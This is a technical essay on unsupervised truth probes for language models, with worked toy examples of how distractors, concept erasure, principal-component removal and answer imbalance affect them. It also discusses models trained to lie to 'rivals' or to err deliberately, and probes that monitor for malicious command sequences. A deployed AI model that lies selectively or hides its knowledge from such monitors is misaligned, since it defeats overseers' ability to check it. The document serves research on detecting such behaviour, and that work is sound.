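LEACE uses labels only to fit the edit. If labels are available for every example the edit is applied to, a still smaller edit is possible. Belrose and colleagues call it *oracle LEACE*:

x′ = x − Σ_xz Σ_zz⁺ (z − E[z])

Here Σ_xz is the covariance between the activations and the labels, Σ_zz⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the labels' covariance matrix, and E[z] is the average label. EleutherAI describes this as a regression in reverse. It predicts the activation from the label, rather than the label from the activation, and keeps the residual plus a constant that preserves the mean activation.

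When the label only names a group, the regression's best prediction for an example is the mean of its group. The residual is therefore the activation minus the group mean, and oracle LEACE becomes

x′ = x − μ_group + μ

One can check this against the formula that EleutherAI gives for two groups, x′ = x + (p − z)δ, where z is now 1 or 0 and p is the share of examples with z = 1. The overall mean is μ = pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀. For an example with z = 1, the formula subtracts

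(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀) = μ₁ − pμ₁ − (1 − p)μ₀ = μ₁ − μ

which leaves x − μ₁ + μ. For z = 0, it adds p(μ₁ − μ₀) = μ − μ₀, which leaves x − μ₀ + μ.

Apart from the constant μ, this is centring within groups. If the label records only the answer word, there are two groups, and oracle LEACE is the centring step of whole-set normalization. If it records both the answer word and the cluster, oracle LEACE is the centring step of Cluster-Norm. Both normalization methods also divide by standard deviations, which is a separate operation. Cluster-Norm is thus a form of concept erasure that uses clusters as guessed labels. After centring, no linear classifier can predict which cluster a training activation came from. Whether this also erases the distractor depends on how well the clusters match it.

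Oracle LEACE and ordinary LEACE often make the same edit to the training data. There are usually far fewer pairs than coordinates, so some linear function of the pair differences matches z exactly, and LEACE then subtracts the same amount as oracle LEACE. In that case, if the added words are known, centring within word groups gives the same centred training differences as applying LEACE to the pair differences. The two methods differ only on new questions, where LEACE does not need the words to be labelled but its fit is less exact.

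EleutherAI warns that oracle LEACE can make the confound easier for a nonlinear classifier to detect. The edit shifts each group by a different amount, so it can leave traces of the label even though it equalizes the means. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted the label better than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE cannot add information about the label, because it applies the same function to every activation. By the derivation above, the warning also applies to Cluster-Norm, so training a nonlinear truth probe on activations normalized within clusters would be risky.

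### Refinements that need truth labels

Some newer methods try to erase the confound while preserving the feature of interest, here truth. They help mainly when the two are correlated, because ordinary erasure can then also damage the representation of truth.

He and colleagues show that ordinary erasure then also leaves part of the confound behind. Suppose the centred pair differences are 3z·e₁ + t·e₂ and that z and t agree in 80% of the questions. The average of z·t is 0.6, so δ points along (3, 0.6), and the only direction left after erasure is (−0.2, 1). The score along it is t − 0.6z:

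| Correct answer | Banana | Shed |
|---|---|---|
| positive | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| negative | −1.6 | −0.4 |

Each word's scores average zero over all the questions, as erasure requires. But among questions with the same correct answer, the score still identifies the word perfectly. He et al. prove that when the confound and the task are associated yes/no labels, any edit that equalizes the confound's group means both overall and within each task class removes all linear signal for the task.

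Their alternative, TC-LEACE, drops the overall condition and equalizes the means only within each class. In the example, the difference between "Banana" and "Shed" among questions with the same correct answer is 6e₁. Removing e₁ leaves t·e₂, which encodes only truth. He and colleagues tested the method on image models. With chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the confound was a chest tube. LEACE lowered diagnostic accuracy and left the tube detectable within each diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered most of the lost accuracy.

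TC-LEACE and SPLINCE both need labels for the task as well as the confound. TC-LEACE uses the task labels to compute the confound's effect within each class, and SPLINCE uses them to preserve the covariance between the activations and the task label while erasing the confound. For a truth probe, the task label is the correct answer, and a researcher who had it for the training questions could train a logistic regression instead. One could use a label-free probe's predictions as the task labels, but if that probe had learned the confound, SPLINCE would preserve the confound.

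Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, first separate the unwanted concept from the task and then apply an existing eraser. This raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples by about 22 points on average, while leaving a similar amount of the concept behind. They too need annotations of the concepts involved. They allow these to come from an automatic discovery procedure, but automatically discovering which statements are true is the problem CCS was supposed to solve.

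### Has anyone tried this before CCS or CRC-TPC?

Researchers have used LEACE before both methods, but no published test seems to have used it to erase a distractor. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used it to erase whether the last token was the positive or the negative answer. This step replaces whole-set normalization and corresponds to the second row of the table of labels to erase, so it generally leaves combinations with the answer word intact. They do not report results without it.

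EleutherAI later used LEACE with an extension of CRC-TPC to erase information about both the answer and which paraphrase of the question an activation came from. A paraphrase's wording is closer to a distractor, but EleutherAI did not measure the effect of erasing it either. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the group's software for label-free probes, does not mention erasure.

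Mallen and colleagues built models that would suit such a test. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They then tested probes on Bob's hard questions and measured how much each one closed the AUROC gap between a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers and one trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts.

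| Training questions | CCS | CRC-TPC |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's easy questions only | 54% | 54% |
| All questions, with both names | 15% | 36% |

Both methods did worse when the training data included both names, even though this data resembled the test questions more closely. The name is a known confound with a label for every prompt, and it may combine with the answer word as "Banana" does. Erasing the name from the pair differences would show how much of the drop in performance comes from that combination. Erasure might not reverse the whole drop, because the models had also learned to produce Bob's wrong answers, and a probe could track those answers instead of the name.

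## Can the strongest directions be removed without naming them?

Erasing a distractor requires a label for it, which researchers cannot supply if they don't know what the distractor is. Because the problem comes from directions with more variance than truth, they could instead delete the strongest directions, whatever those encode. A milder alternative, which Canavan and colleagues tried on political statements and online comments, is to keep many directions and combine their scores.

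### Dropping the top components

The blind rule starts from the centred pair differences, d. The researcher computes their principal components w₁, w₂ and so on, in order of decreasing variance, and subtracts the part of each pair difference that lies along the first k:

d′ = d − (w₁·d)w₁ − … − (w_k·d)w_k

The probe then trains on what is left. For CRC-TPC, this means using component k + 1 instead of the first. For CCS, the researcher removes the same k directions from the normalized activations of both versions. The rule needs no labels, but the researcher has to choose k.

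The rule has a precedent in work on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent single words. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) subtracts the average vector and projects out a few of the strongest directions, which improves results on tests of word similarity. The top directions largely encode how common a word is. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) applies the same procedure to representations from pretrained language models.

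To see what the rule does to a truth probe, let the centred pair difference be

d = b·z·e₁ + a·t·e₂

As before, z is 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and t is 1 or −1 depending on the correct answer. The distractor has strength b and truth has strength a. If z and t are balanced and independent, the variance is b² along e₁ and a² along e₂.

| b | a | Variance along e₁ | Variance along e₂ | What k = 1 removes | What remains | CRC-TPC accuracy before | CRC-TPC accuracy after |
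|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 1 | Distractor | t·e₂ | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | Truth | 0.5z·e₁ | 100% | 50% |

With b = 3, removing one component works as well as centring within the word groups, and the researcher doesn't need to know that there are two words. With b = 0.5, CRC-TPC was already perfect before the component was removed, and removing it makes the method fail. Labels would not help after that, because what remains in the activations depends only on the added word.

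The researcher cannot tell from the pair differences alone which situation applies. With b = 3 and a = 1, the four possible points are the corners of a rectangle six units long and two units wide. With b = 1 and a = 3, the rectangle is the same but rotated by a quarter turn. A rule that uses only the variances treats the two cases alike, so choosing k = 1 means assuming that the strongest feature is not truth.

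### How many components?

Suppose a second distractor, y, contributes 2y·e₃ to the pair difference. With b = 3 and a = 1, the three variances are now 9, 4 and 1.

| k | Strongest remaining feature | CRC-TPC accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First distractor | 50% |
| 1 | Second distractor | 50% |
| 2 | Truth | 100% |
| 3 | None (in real data, noise) | 50% |

Removing the k strongest directions works only when k = 2. With a smaller k, CRC-TPC does no better than before, though another method could still find the truth direction. A larger k also removes the truth direction.

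A plot of the variances might show where the strong features end and the noise begins. In this example it would show three strong features, but not which one is truth. To find out, the researcher could read the questions with the most extreme scores along each component, as Schouten and Bloem did when they found the mood distractor in COPA, but the rule would then depend on knowing what the components represent.

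Mu and Viswanath suggest removing about one direction for every hundred coordinates, which would be about 41 directions for a model with 4,096 coordinates, such as GPT-J. They didn't need an exact number, because a similarity score between two words uses all the remaining directions, so losing one useful direction probably does little harm. CRC-TPC uses only one direction. Mu and Viswanath also found that the best number to remove depends on the task, which they could measure because they had human similarity ratings to compare with.

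Removing the top component does not help much when two features are about equally strong. Let a = b = 1, and suppose each feature splits the questions exactly in half, but z and t agree slightly more often than they disagree. The top component then lies exactly halfway between e₁ and e₂, however small the chance correlation is. Removing it leaves the score (t − z)/√2, which is zero whenever z and t agree. CRC-TPC is at chance on those questions, which are about half the total, so its accuracy is about 75%, the same as before the removal.

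### What the top component encodes in real data

Blindly removing the strongest direction would do harm on ordinary film reviews. Farquhar and colleagues found that the first component classified sentiment well with unmodified prompts on Chinchilla, so dropping it would discard the direction the researcher wants.

Results from earlier experiments show how much the right k varies:

| Questions | Model | What the first component separates | Smallest useful k for CRC-TPC |
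|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, ordinary prompt | Chinchilla | Sentiment | 0 |
| Film reviews with random words | Chinchilla | Random word | At least 1 |
| Text topics with random words | Chinchilla | Correct topic | 0 |
| Locations of cities, activations from the full stop | Llama-2-7B | Something other than truth | 1 |

The first two rows use the same model and the same kind of review, and the second and third contain the same two random words. So neither the dataset nor the presence of a distractor determines k. Combining the rule with Cluster-Norm would not help, because in the random-word experiment on Mistral-7B, clustering moved sentiment to the first component, which k = 1 would delete.

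### Truth can survive the loss of a direction

The toy case exaggerates the damage in one respect, because it confines truth to a single direction with no noise. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) tested how much depends on one direction in practice. Following an idea of Nora Belrose's, he trained CCS probes over 20 rounds, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. He used datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy.

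For UnifiedQA, with all these datasets combined, removing the first probe's direction lowered CCS's accuracy only from 92% to 91%, and it declined only slightly over the 20 rounds. But when Roger removed the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%, as expected from the theorem behind LEACE.

Roger removed the directions of CCS probes, not principal components, so the experiment is not a test of the blind rule. Still, a small example shows that truth can outlast a principal component too. Let the pair difference have the coordinates

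(2t + √3·n, t)

where n is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Truth affects both coordinates, but the noise affects only the first. The variances are 7 and 1 and the covariance is 2, which makes the principal components roughly (0.96, 0.29) and (−0.29, 0.96).

| Score used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First component | 91% |
| Second component, which is all that remains with k = 1 | 77% |
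| Sum of the two | 99% |

Dropping the first component lowers accuracy by 14 points here but doesn't wipe out the signal. Distractors can survive in the same way. If we replace t with z in the example, the remaining direction still identifies the added word 77% of the time. So dropping the top component may not achieve concept erasure, even when that component follows the distractor. Concept erasure would require removing the difference between the group means, (4, 2), which is about 10 degrees away from the top component.

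### Keeping many directions and weighting them

In the noisy example, the sum of the components beats either one alone. This is one reason to combine directions. Canavan and colleagues give another: even if the most salient concept is the wrong one, one of the next few may be the right one. They score each question with a weighted sum, called an ensemble:

S = α₁(w₁·d) + α₂(w₂·d) + … + α_N(w_N·d)

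The directions w₁ to w_N are either the first N principal components or N random directions, with N = 128 or 256. CRC-TPC is the special case that gives the first component a weight of 1 and the rest 0. The blind rule gives the weight of 1 to component k + 1 instead. Canavan and colleagues spread the weight over all N directions using one of two rules.

**Consensus-weighting** uses no labels and adds directions to an ensemble one at a time. Each new direction classifies the training questions by the sign of its score. If its classifications match the current ensemble's on more than half of the questions, it gets a weight of 1; otherwise, it gets −1. Without this step, the scores could cancel out. In the noisy example, the two components agree on 68% of the questions, so the rule adds them, which gives the 99% in the table. Subtracting one from the other would have given 80%.

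However, the rule adjusts only the signs of the scores, not their sizes. In the toy case with b = 3 and a = 1, the two components have the scores 3z and t. They agree on exactly half of the questions, so the second gets a weight of −1 and the ensemble's score is 3z − t, which always has the same sign as z. Under this rule, the ensemble's sign would match truth only if truth contributed to enough of the other components to outweigh the distractor.

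**Easy-to-hard weighting** uses labels from an easier task. Canavan and colleagues took simple statements that one number is larger than another and calculated each direction's AUROC on them, A_i. The weights are

α_i = exp((A_i − 0.5)/0.1) / Σ_j exp((A_j − 0.5)/0.1)

The 0.5 appears in every term and cancels. The 0.1, called the temperature, controls how much more weight the best directions get. A direction with an AUROC of 0.9 gets e⁴ ≈ 55 times the weight of one at 0.5. If one of 128 components has an AUROC of 0.9 and the rest have 0.5, that component gets 30% of the weight and each of the others gets about 0.55%. A distractor with a score of 3z then contributes 0.0165z, while truth contributes 0.30t, so the distractor no longer determines the answer. This works only if the direction that separates true from false number comparisons does the same for the hard questions.

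The signs of principal components are arbitrary, so a component that tracks truth well may rank the easy statements backwards. If its AUROC on them were 0.1, the formula would give it 1/55 of the weight of a useless component, although reversing it would raise its AUROC to 0.9. A researcher can avoid this by first reversing every component whose AUROC on the easy statements is below 0.5.

Random directions seem less promising than principal components, because each mixes all the features in proportion to their strength. In the toy case, a direction at an angle φ to e₁ gives the score 3z·cos φ + t·sin φ. The distractor determines the sign whenever |tan φ| is less than 3, which holds for about 80% of directions in the plane. Consensus-weighting then gives the distractor's contributions the same sign, while the signs of truth's contributions remain roughly random.

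When truth is the strong feature, the same effect favours it. Roger found that random, untrained probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. One of the original CCS paper's authors replied that this probably did not hold for most models and datasets. Roger had also used labels to orient the probes, which inflates such averages.

### Political statements and online comments

Canavan and colleagues included the ensembles in their tests on political statements and online comments. The political statements come from LIAR, a dataset drawn from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each prompt gave a statement followed by one of two claims, that it was factually correct or that it was politically left-wing, and asked whether the claim was true or false. Only the wording of the claim indicated which feature the method should look for.

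The online comments come from Civil Comments, a dataset from a news site. Here the claim was that a comment was toxic or that it was sexually explicit.

| Dataset | Feature in the prompt | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | Political leaning | Factual correctness | All methods matched political leaning better |
| LIAR | Factual correctness | Political leaning | Only ensembles of principal components matched factual correctness better |
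| Civil Comments | Toxicity | Sexual explicitness | Methods generally did well on toxicity |
| Civil Comments | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity | All methods except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better |

Several methods failed on factual correctness, including CCS, CRC-TPC, ensembles of random probes, a probe trained on the easy labels alone, and a probe trained on a weighted sum of the CCS loss and a supervised loss on the easy statements. Bootstrapped prompting, the exception on Civil Comments, repeatedly puts the model's earlier answers into the prompt as worked examples instead of training a probe.

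The success on LIAR is modest. An ensemble counted as an exception if it agreed more often with factual correctness than with political leaning, so agreement rates of 56% and 52% would have qualified. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) later summarized the study in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, describing the gains from ensembles as occasional and unreliable. They had also chosen the layer for its results on mathematics problems, and another layer might suit political statements better.

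Principal components help on LIAR but not on Civil Comments, possibly because the components' scores are uncorrelated by construction. Two uncorrelated features, such as those in LIAR, can each have their own component, and an ensemble can weight them separately. In Civil Comments, however, sexually explicit comments are often also toxic. If the model represents both features and they are correlated, they cannot each align perfectly with a different component, so at least one component will mix them. Canavan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it leaves open why consensus-weighting would favour factual correctness.

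### Giving every direction the same variance

Strong distractors dominate an ensemble partly because their scores are large. Dividing each direction's scores by their standard deviation on the training set gives every direction a variance of 1. When Canavan and colleagues tried this on the mathematics problems in which a professor endorses one of the solutions, it made performance worse.

This is surprising given the toy case, where rescaling turns the scores 3z and t into z and t, which removes the distractor's advantage. But an ensemble of 256 principal components also contains many weak directions that may be little more than noise. Suppose truth has a standard deviation of 1 along one component, the other 255 contain only independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and every weight is 1 or −1.

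| | Truth | Combined noise (standard deviation) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 1 | 1.6 | 73% |
| Rescaled scores | 1 | 16 | 52% |

Rescaling makes each noise direction ten times as strong and leaves the truth direction at its original strength. It also can't stop a random direction from following the distractor, because dividing a score such as 3z·cos φ + t·sin φ by its standard deviation shrinks the distractor and truth terms equally.

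If noise caused the loss, rescaling might work better with fewer components, or with easy-to-hard weights, which can suppress directions that carry no information. Canavan and colleagues tested rescaling with only one distractor, so the result may also differ on LIAR, where ensembles of principal components had some success without rescaling.

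## When does the removal take truth out too?

Dropping the strongest directions removes truth whenever truth is one of them. Centring within groups and erasing a known confound each target a particular feature, but they can also remove truth because both subtract averages. If most questions in a group have the same correct answer, the group's average contains part of the truth signal, and subtracting it removes that part.

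### A confound that tends to agree with truth

Suppose that in the film-review example the added word and the correct answer agree (z = t) in a share p of the questions, with both words and both answers still equally common. The average of t is then p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 in the "Banana" group and −(2p − 1) in the "Shed" group. Centring within the groups turns the truth score t into

t − (2p − 1)z

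Since the average of z·t is also 2p − 1, the variance of this score is

1 − 2(2p − 1)² + (2p − 1)² = 1 − (2p − 1)²

| Agreement p | Size of the score where word and answer agree | Size where they disagree | Share of truth's variance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | No such questions | 0 |

Applying LEACE to the pair differences, with the added word as the label, gives the same scores.

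Without noise, the score still has the right sign for every question when agreement is below 100%, so the harm depends on what else the activations contain. If a second distractor has a variance of 0.5, CRC-TPC picks truth over it only when agreement is below about 85%. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 along the truth direction also causes sign errors, and these become more common as agreement rises. The sign of the centred score is right for 98% of the questions at 50% agreement, 83% at 80% agreement and only 60% at 95% agreement. Cluster-Norm avoids this loss of accuracy on test questions because it centres within clusters only during training.

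Leaving the confound in can even give higher accuracy. At p = 95%, a probe that detects only the added word classifies 95% of the reviews correctly. But all its errors are on examples where the confound and the truth disagree, and those may be the examples that matter. For instance, if the confound is what most people believe, such a probe would be wrong on the questions most people get wrong.

Work on concept erasure in general also describes this loss. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites several earlier papers suggesting that linear methods remove task information along with the unwanted concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) treats some loss as expected. When z and t agree 100% of the time, they are the same label, so any method that erases z, linear or not, also erases t.

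### When the two labels always coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies data of this kind using a simple game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial. The prescribed answer always matches the true bit with allies, so p = 100%, and never matches it with rivals.

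Jayabahu used supervised probes in this study, training logistic regressions with the correct labels. The main comparisons involve no erasure, so they show what a probe can learn from such data, not how much information a particular edit destroys. One of the models was Google's open model Gemma-2-9B, which Jayabahu had trained with rewards until it lied to rivals in every trial evaluated. Across three training runs, probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. They ranked the rival trials almost perfectly by the prescribed answer instead. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations.

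The reversal does not always happen. Llama-3.1-8B (in one of its two training runs on this task) and Mistral-7B learned to give rivals a constant answer whatever the bit was. In these cases, probes fitted on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969, respectively, for the true bit. Training labels that fit both features equally well do not determine which one a probe will track on new questions, and training without labels provides even less information to distinguish them.

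Centring the ally trials by prescribed answer would remove truth completely. If an equal number of rival trials were added, the prescribed answer would agree with truth 50% of the time, and the same centring would leave all of truth's variance. The remedy is therefore to find questions on which the confound and truth disagree, which is hard without knowing the true answers.

Jayabahu warns against overinterpreting the perfect scores. The mixed probes had about 700 training examples instead of 350, and they needed labelled rival trials. They may also have read a stored copy of the bit, since the prompt states it. In a version where Gemma-2-9B had to compute the bit by comparing two quantities, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers.

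### One answer is much more common than the other

Centring can remove truth even without a confound. Let q be the share of questions whose correct answer is the positive one. The average of t is 2q − 1, and whole-set centring leaves t − (2q − 1), with a variance of

1 − (2q − 1)² = 4q(1 − q)

This is 0.64 if 80% of the questions have the same answer, 0.36 at 90%, 0.04 at 99%, and zero at 100%. The formula matches the one for a correlated confound because that case has the same problem, with each word group unbalanced even though the dataset as a whole is balanced.

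The imbalance in question is in how often the positive answer is correct. True and false statements are always equally common, because every contrast pair contains one of each. Burns and colleagues used data in which each answer was correct equally often, and a researcher normally needs labels to arrange that.

*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, illustrates this objection with three questions, only one of which has a positive correct answer. Centring pushes one of the other two to the wrong side of zero, so even a probe along the truth direction gets only 66.7% right. This can happen when truth is stronger in some pairs than in others. If the truth scores are 1, −0.5 and −3.5, their average is −1, and subtracting it gives 2, 0.5 and −2.5, which leaves the second question with the wrong sign.

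The post also reports tests on some of the models and datasets from the original CCS study, with one of the two answers made rarer. On film reviews, accuracy and AUROC fell considerably once the split reached 20/80, where 64% of truth's variance remains. On RTE, a textual entailment dataset, the drop was smaller and became considerable only at 10/90, where 36% remains. CCS was surprisingly robust on some datasets. Accuracy therefore depends on how strong truth is compared with everything else, as well as on the remaining variance that the formula gives.

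Such splits are likely in practice. The post's example is asking whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic for humanity, where the answer should nearly always be no.

### A surprise with mathematics solutions

Canavan and colleagues tested imbalance by showing Llama 3.1 8B solutions to GSM8K problems one at a time. They varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0 to 100% and measured how well each probe ranked correct test solutions above incorrect ones. According to the formula, both extremes should be equally bad, since every training question then has the same correct answer.

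CCS and CRC-TPC did much worse when trained only on correct solutions than when trained on a balanced set. But when the training set contained only incorrect solutions, both methods did at least as well as with a balanced set. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it.

One possible explanation is that the relevant share is how often the model represents a solution as correct, not how often it is correct. The formula assumes that the model represents every wrong solution as equally false, but some errors are easier to miss than others. Suppose the model represents 30% of the wrong solutions and 95% of the right ones as correct. Centring would then leave 84% of the variance in these judgements among the wrong solutions and 19% among the right ones. One could test this explanation by asking the model directly whether each solution is correct and checking whether its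 answers vary more among the wrong ones.

If this explanation is right, an unbalanced training set does less harm when the model is often unsure or mistaken about the questions in it. That would help little in monitoring, where most examples are plainly harmless. Canavan and colleagues also tested a monitoring task, using sequences of ten computer commands that were either safe or part of an attempt to download and run malicious software. When 99 or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only a probe trained on labelled easy statements, which does not use those sequences, exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model, where CCS had reached 0.75 with balanced training data.

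### Balance inside each cluster

With Cluster-Norm, a balanced dataset is not enough. If cluster c contains a share w_c of the questions, and a share q_c of those have the positive answer, the share of truth's variance left is

Σ w_c · 4q_c(1 − q_c)

The command sequences show how a dataset can acquire a damaging split by accident. Canavan and colleagues took them from an earlier experiment in which a weaker model sometimes replaced the main model's commands. It replaced at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. Suppose half of the sequences are safe, and that clusters form according to whether the weaker model contributed. One cluster then has 29% of the sequences, all of them safe, and keeps none of truth's variance. The other has 71%, of which about 30% are safe, and keeps 83%. Overall, 0.71 × 0.83 = 59% of the variance remains. Nobody has checked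 whether the activations separate the sequences in this way.

Centring small clusters also removes some of the truth feature by chance. If n questions from a balanced dataset land in a cluster at random, centring leaves 1 − 1/n of truth's variance on average. For a cluster of five, the minimum size that Laurito and colleagues allow, 80% remains on average, but there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five questions have the same answer and none remains. This loss is fairly harmless, because every other feature unrelated to the clusters shrinks by the same fraction, so truth keeps its place when features are ranked by variance.

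### When the pair mean contains the answer

The risk of removing truth is much greater if the clusters form by correct answer. Laurito and colleagues say that clustering by pair means effectively doesn't depend on truth, because truth cancels out in the average.

But the correct answer can be present in another form. A favourable review is favourable whichever answer follows it, so its sentiment does not cancel. In film-review questions, the sentiment of the review is also the correct answer. If h is the direction in which the model represents it, the pair mean becomes

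m + z·u + t·h

where m stands for the rest of the question and z·u for the added word. Different correct answers then add 4|h|² to the average squared distance between two pair means, just as different added words add 4|u|². The clustering algorithm has no way to tell these two causes apart. Cluster-Norm needs u to be strong enough to shape the clusters and h to be too weak to do so. If h dominates, each cluster has mostly one answer. At 90% purity centring leaves 36% of truth's variance, and at 100% it leaves none.

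Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that Cluster-Norm depends on the pair mean holding no such information, and say this seems to be true in practice. Their results partly support this. With random words on Mistral-7B, Cluster-Norm raised CRC-TPC's accuracy to 81%, which would be very unlikely if the clusters had sorted the reviews cleanly by sentiment. It also did no visible harm on CommonClaim, where there was nothing for clustering to improve. However, these accuracies only rule out severe damage. Clusters with an 80/20 split would still leave 64% of truth's variance, which may be enough for the probe to find truth once the distractor is gone. The random-word experiment was also a favourable case, because the activations came from the added word itself.

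The pair mean may contain the answer. A model that can answer a question must have computed the answer before the answer word appears, and Mistral-7B classified 86% of the reviews correctly when asked directly. This information may still be present at the last token.

Schouten and Bloem provide more direct evidence. They gave Llama-2-7B sentences that placed a city in the right or wrong country, each with and without a negation, and found three perpendicular directions that together encode truth and negation. The first separates true sentences from false ones, the second separates sentences by whether the country is right, regardless of negation, and the third separates sentences by whether they contain a negation. A sentence and its negation name the same country, so they have the same value along the second direction. Their average keeps that value, and so still encodes whether the city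 is in that country.

This shows that a pair mean can contain the answer, but not that the feature is strong enough to shape clusters, since the city's name and location may matter far more. Removing truth along with the distracting features might also explain why Cluster-Norm made probes worse on Phi-2 in the Alice experiment, though the published accuracies are not enough to confirm this.

### Checks that need few or no labels

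For some tasks, a researcher can balance the answers without knowing them. If each question asks which of two solutions is better, putting the two in random order makes "Response 1" the right answer about half the time. This does not work for questions about a single item, such as whether a command sequence is malicious. Asking whether the sequence is malicious half the time and whether it is safe the other half would balance the correct answers. But if nearly all sequences are safe, the wording of the question almost determines the answer, so it becomes a confound correlated with truth. Clustering by wording would bring the imbalance back within each cluster.

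Canavan and colleagues suggest another approach, resampling the training set with rough labels from a weak classifier, such as the model's own direct answers. The gain depends on how rare the rarer answer is. Suppose the classifier correctly classifies 80% of safe sequences and 80% of malicious ones, and the researcher draws half of the new training set from the sequences it flags as malicious and half from the rest. If 10% of the original sequences are malicious, resampling raises their share to about 17% and the remaining variance of truth from 0.36 to 0.56. If only 1% are malicious, their share rises to about 2% and the remaining variance from 0.04 to 0.08. Canavan and colleagues add that salient distractors and unanswerable questions could spoil the rough labels.

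A few reliable labels are enough to measure the damage from clustering. Two questions drawn at random from the same cluster have different correct answers with probability 2q_c(1 − q_c), which is half of the variance that centring leaves. The researcher can therefore pick a training question at random, pick another from its cluster, and have someone answer both. After 50 draws, doubling the share of pairs with different answers gives an estimate of how much of truth's variance remains overall. If the answers differ in 20 of the 50 pairs, about 80% remains, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The same procedure works for whole-set normalization, with the entire dataset as one cluster. If some questions are too hard for anyone to answer, the estimate has to come from easier ones, and it is reliable only if clustering affects both kinds alike.

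The model's own answers can replace the human ones, but they make clusters look more balanced than they are. If a model is right 86% of the time and a cluster contains only favourable reviews, it will call 86% of them positive. Taken at face value, this suggests that 48% of truth's variance remains, when in fact none does. With a known accuracy a, equal for both answers, the true share follows from the observed share s:

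2q − 1 = (2s − 1)/(2a − 1)

Here this gives 0.72/0.72 = 1, so q = 1, as it should be. The correction fails if the model's answers follow the distractor, as they might when prompts include Alice's opinion.

After the edit, one can check without labels whether any feature still reverses between the two versions of a question. For any direction, one can divide the variance of the pair differences by the sum of the variances of the positive and negative activations. The ratio is 2 if the two versions always have opposite scores, 1 if their scores are unrelated, and 0 if they are always the same. Schouten and Bloem rank directions by this ratio or by the corresponding difference in variance. When they used the difference, one direction clearly stood out on Amazon product reviews, where CCS was reliable. On SNLI, an entailment dataset where CCS varied with its random start, the values were much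 more evenly spread.

The comparison should use pairs that were not used to choose the directions, because with thousands of coordinates, some direction will always seem to reverse in the training pairs. If a direction stood out before the edit and none does afterwards, the edit has removed the main feature that reverses with the answer, and the researcher should suspect that this feature was truth. If a direction still stands out, it may be truth or another distractor. On COPA, the direction that stood out most was the mood of the answers, which could not be seen from the variances alone.

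## Must one already know which features are confounds?

A researcher needs information from outside the activations to decide whether the direction that stands out represents truth or a distractor. This information can be a list of confounds, but some methods need only a general assumption about how distractors behave, and others use knowledge about truth instead.

### What each method requires

| Method | What the researcher must know or assume | What happens if this is missing or wrong |
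|---|---|---|
| Whole-set normalization | Which answer word ends each version | The answer word itself dominates the probe |
| Concept erasure | The distractor's label for every training example | Distractors without labels remain |
| Cluster-Norm | That distractors shape the pair means and truth does not | The distractor remains, or the clusters follow the correct answer and truth disappears |
| Dropping top components | How many distractors have more variance than truth | A distractor remains, or truth disappears |
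| VINC | Which rewordings leave the truth of a statement unchanged | The method penalizes truth along with the distractors |
| CCS plus easy labels | The answers to some easier questions, and that the same direction encodes truth in both sets | The labels point the probe in the wrong direction |

Concept erasure requires the most knowledge about the distractor and none about truth. VINC and CCS with easy labels require some knowledge about truth but none about the distractor, so a researcher can at least try them against distractors that nobody has identified.

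### VINC: asking the same question in several ways

VINC (variance, invariance, negative covariance) is EleutherAI's extension of CRC-TPC. It uses the fact that rewording a statement should not change whether it is true. The researcher writes every question in k different wordings and averages the activations of the k positive versions, then does the same for the negative versions. Call these averages m⁺ and m⁻. For a direction w of length 1, VINC computes three quantities:

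- variance: Var(w·m⁺) + Var(w·m⁻)
- negative covariance: −2 Cov(w·m⁺, w·m⁻)
- invariance: minus the average variance of the scores among wordings of the same question, computed for each answer and added up

The variance and negative covariance terms come from CRC-TPC. The invariance term is zero if all the wordings of a question get the same score, and negative otherwise. VINC picks the w that maximizes a weighted sum of the three terms. This sum has the form wᵀAw for a symmetric matrix A, so the best w is the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue. Unlike CCS, VINC therefore gives a result that doesn't depend on random starting weights.

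The film-review example shows what the wordings add. There, truth contributes 0.5t to a positive version and −0.5t to a negative one, while the combination of the added word with the answer word contributes 1.5z and −1.5z. With every weight set to 1, the totals are:

| Feature | Variance | Negative covariance | Invariance | Total |
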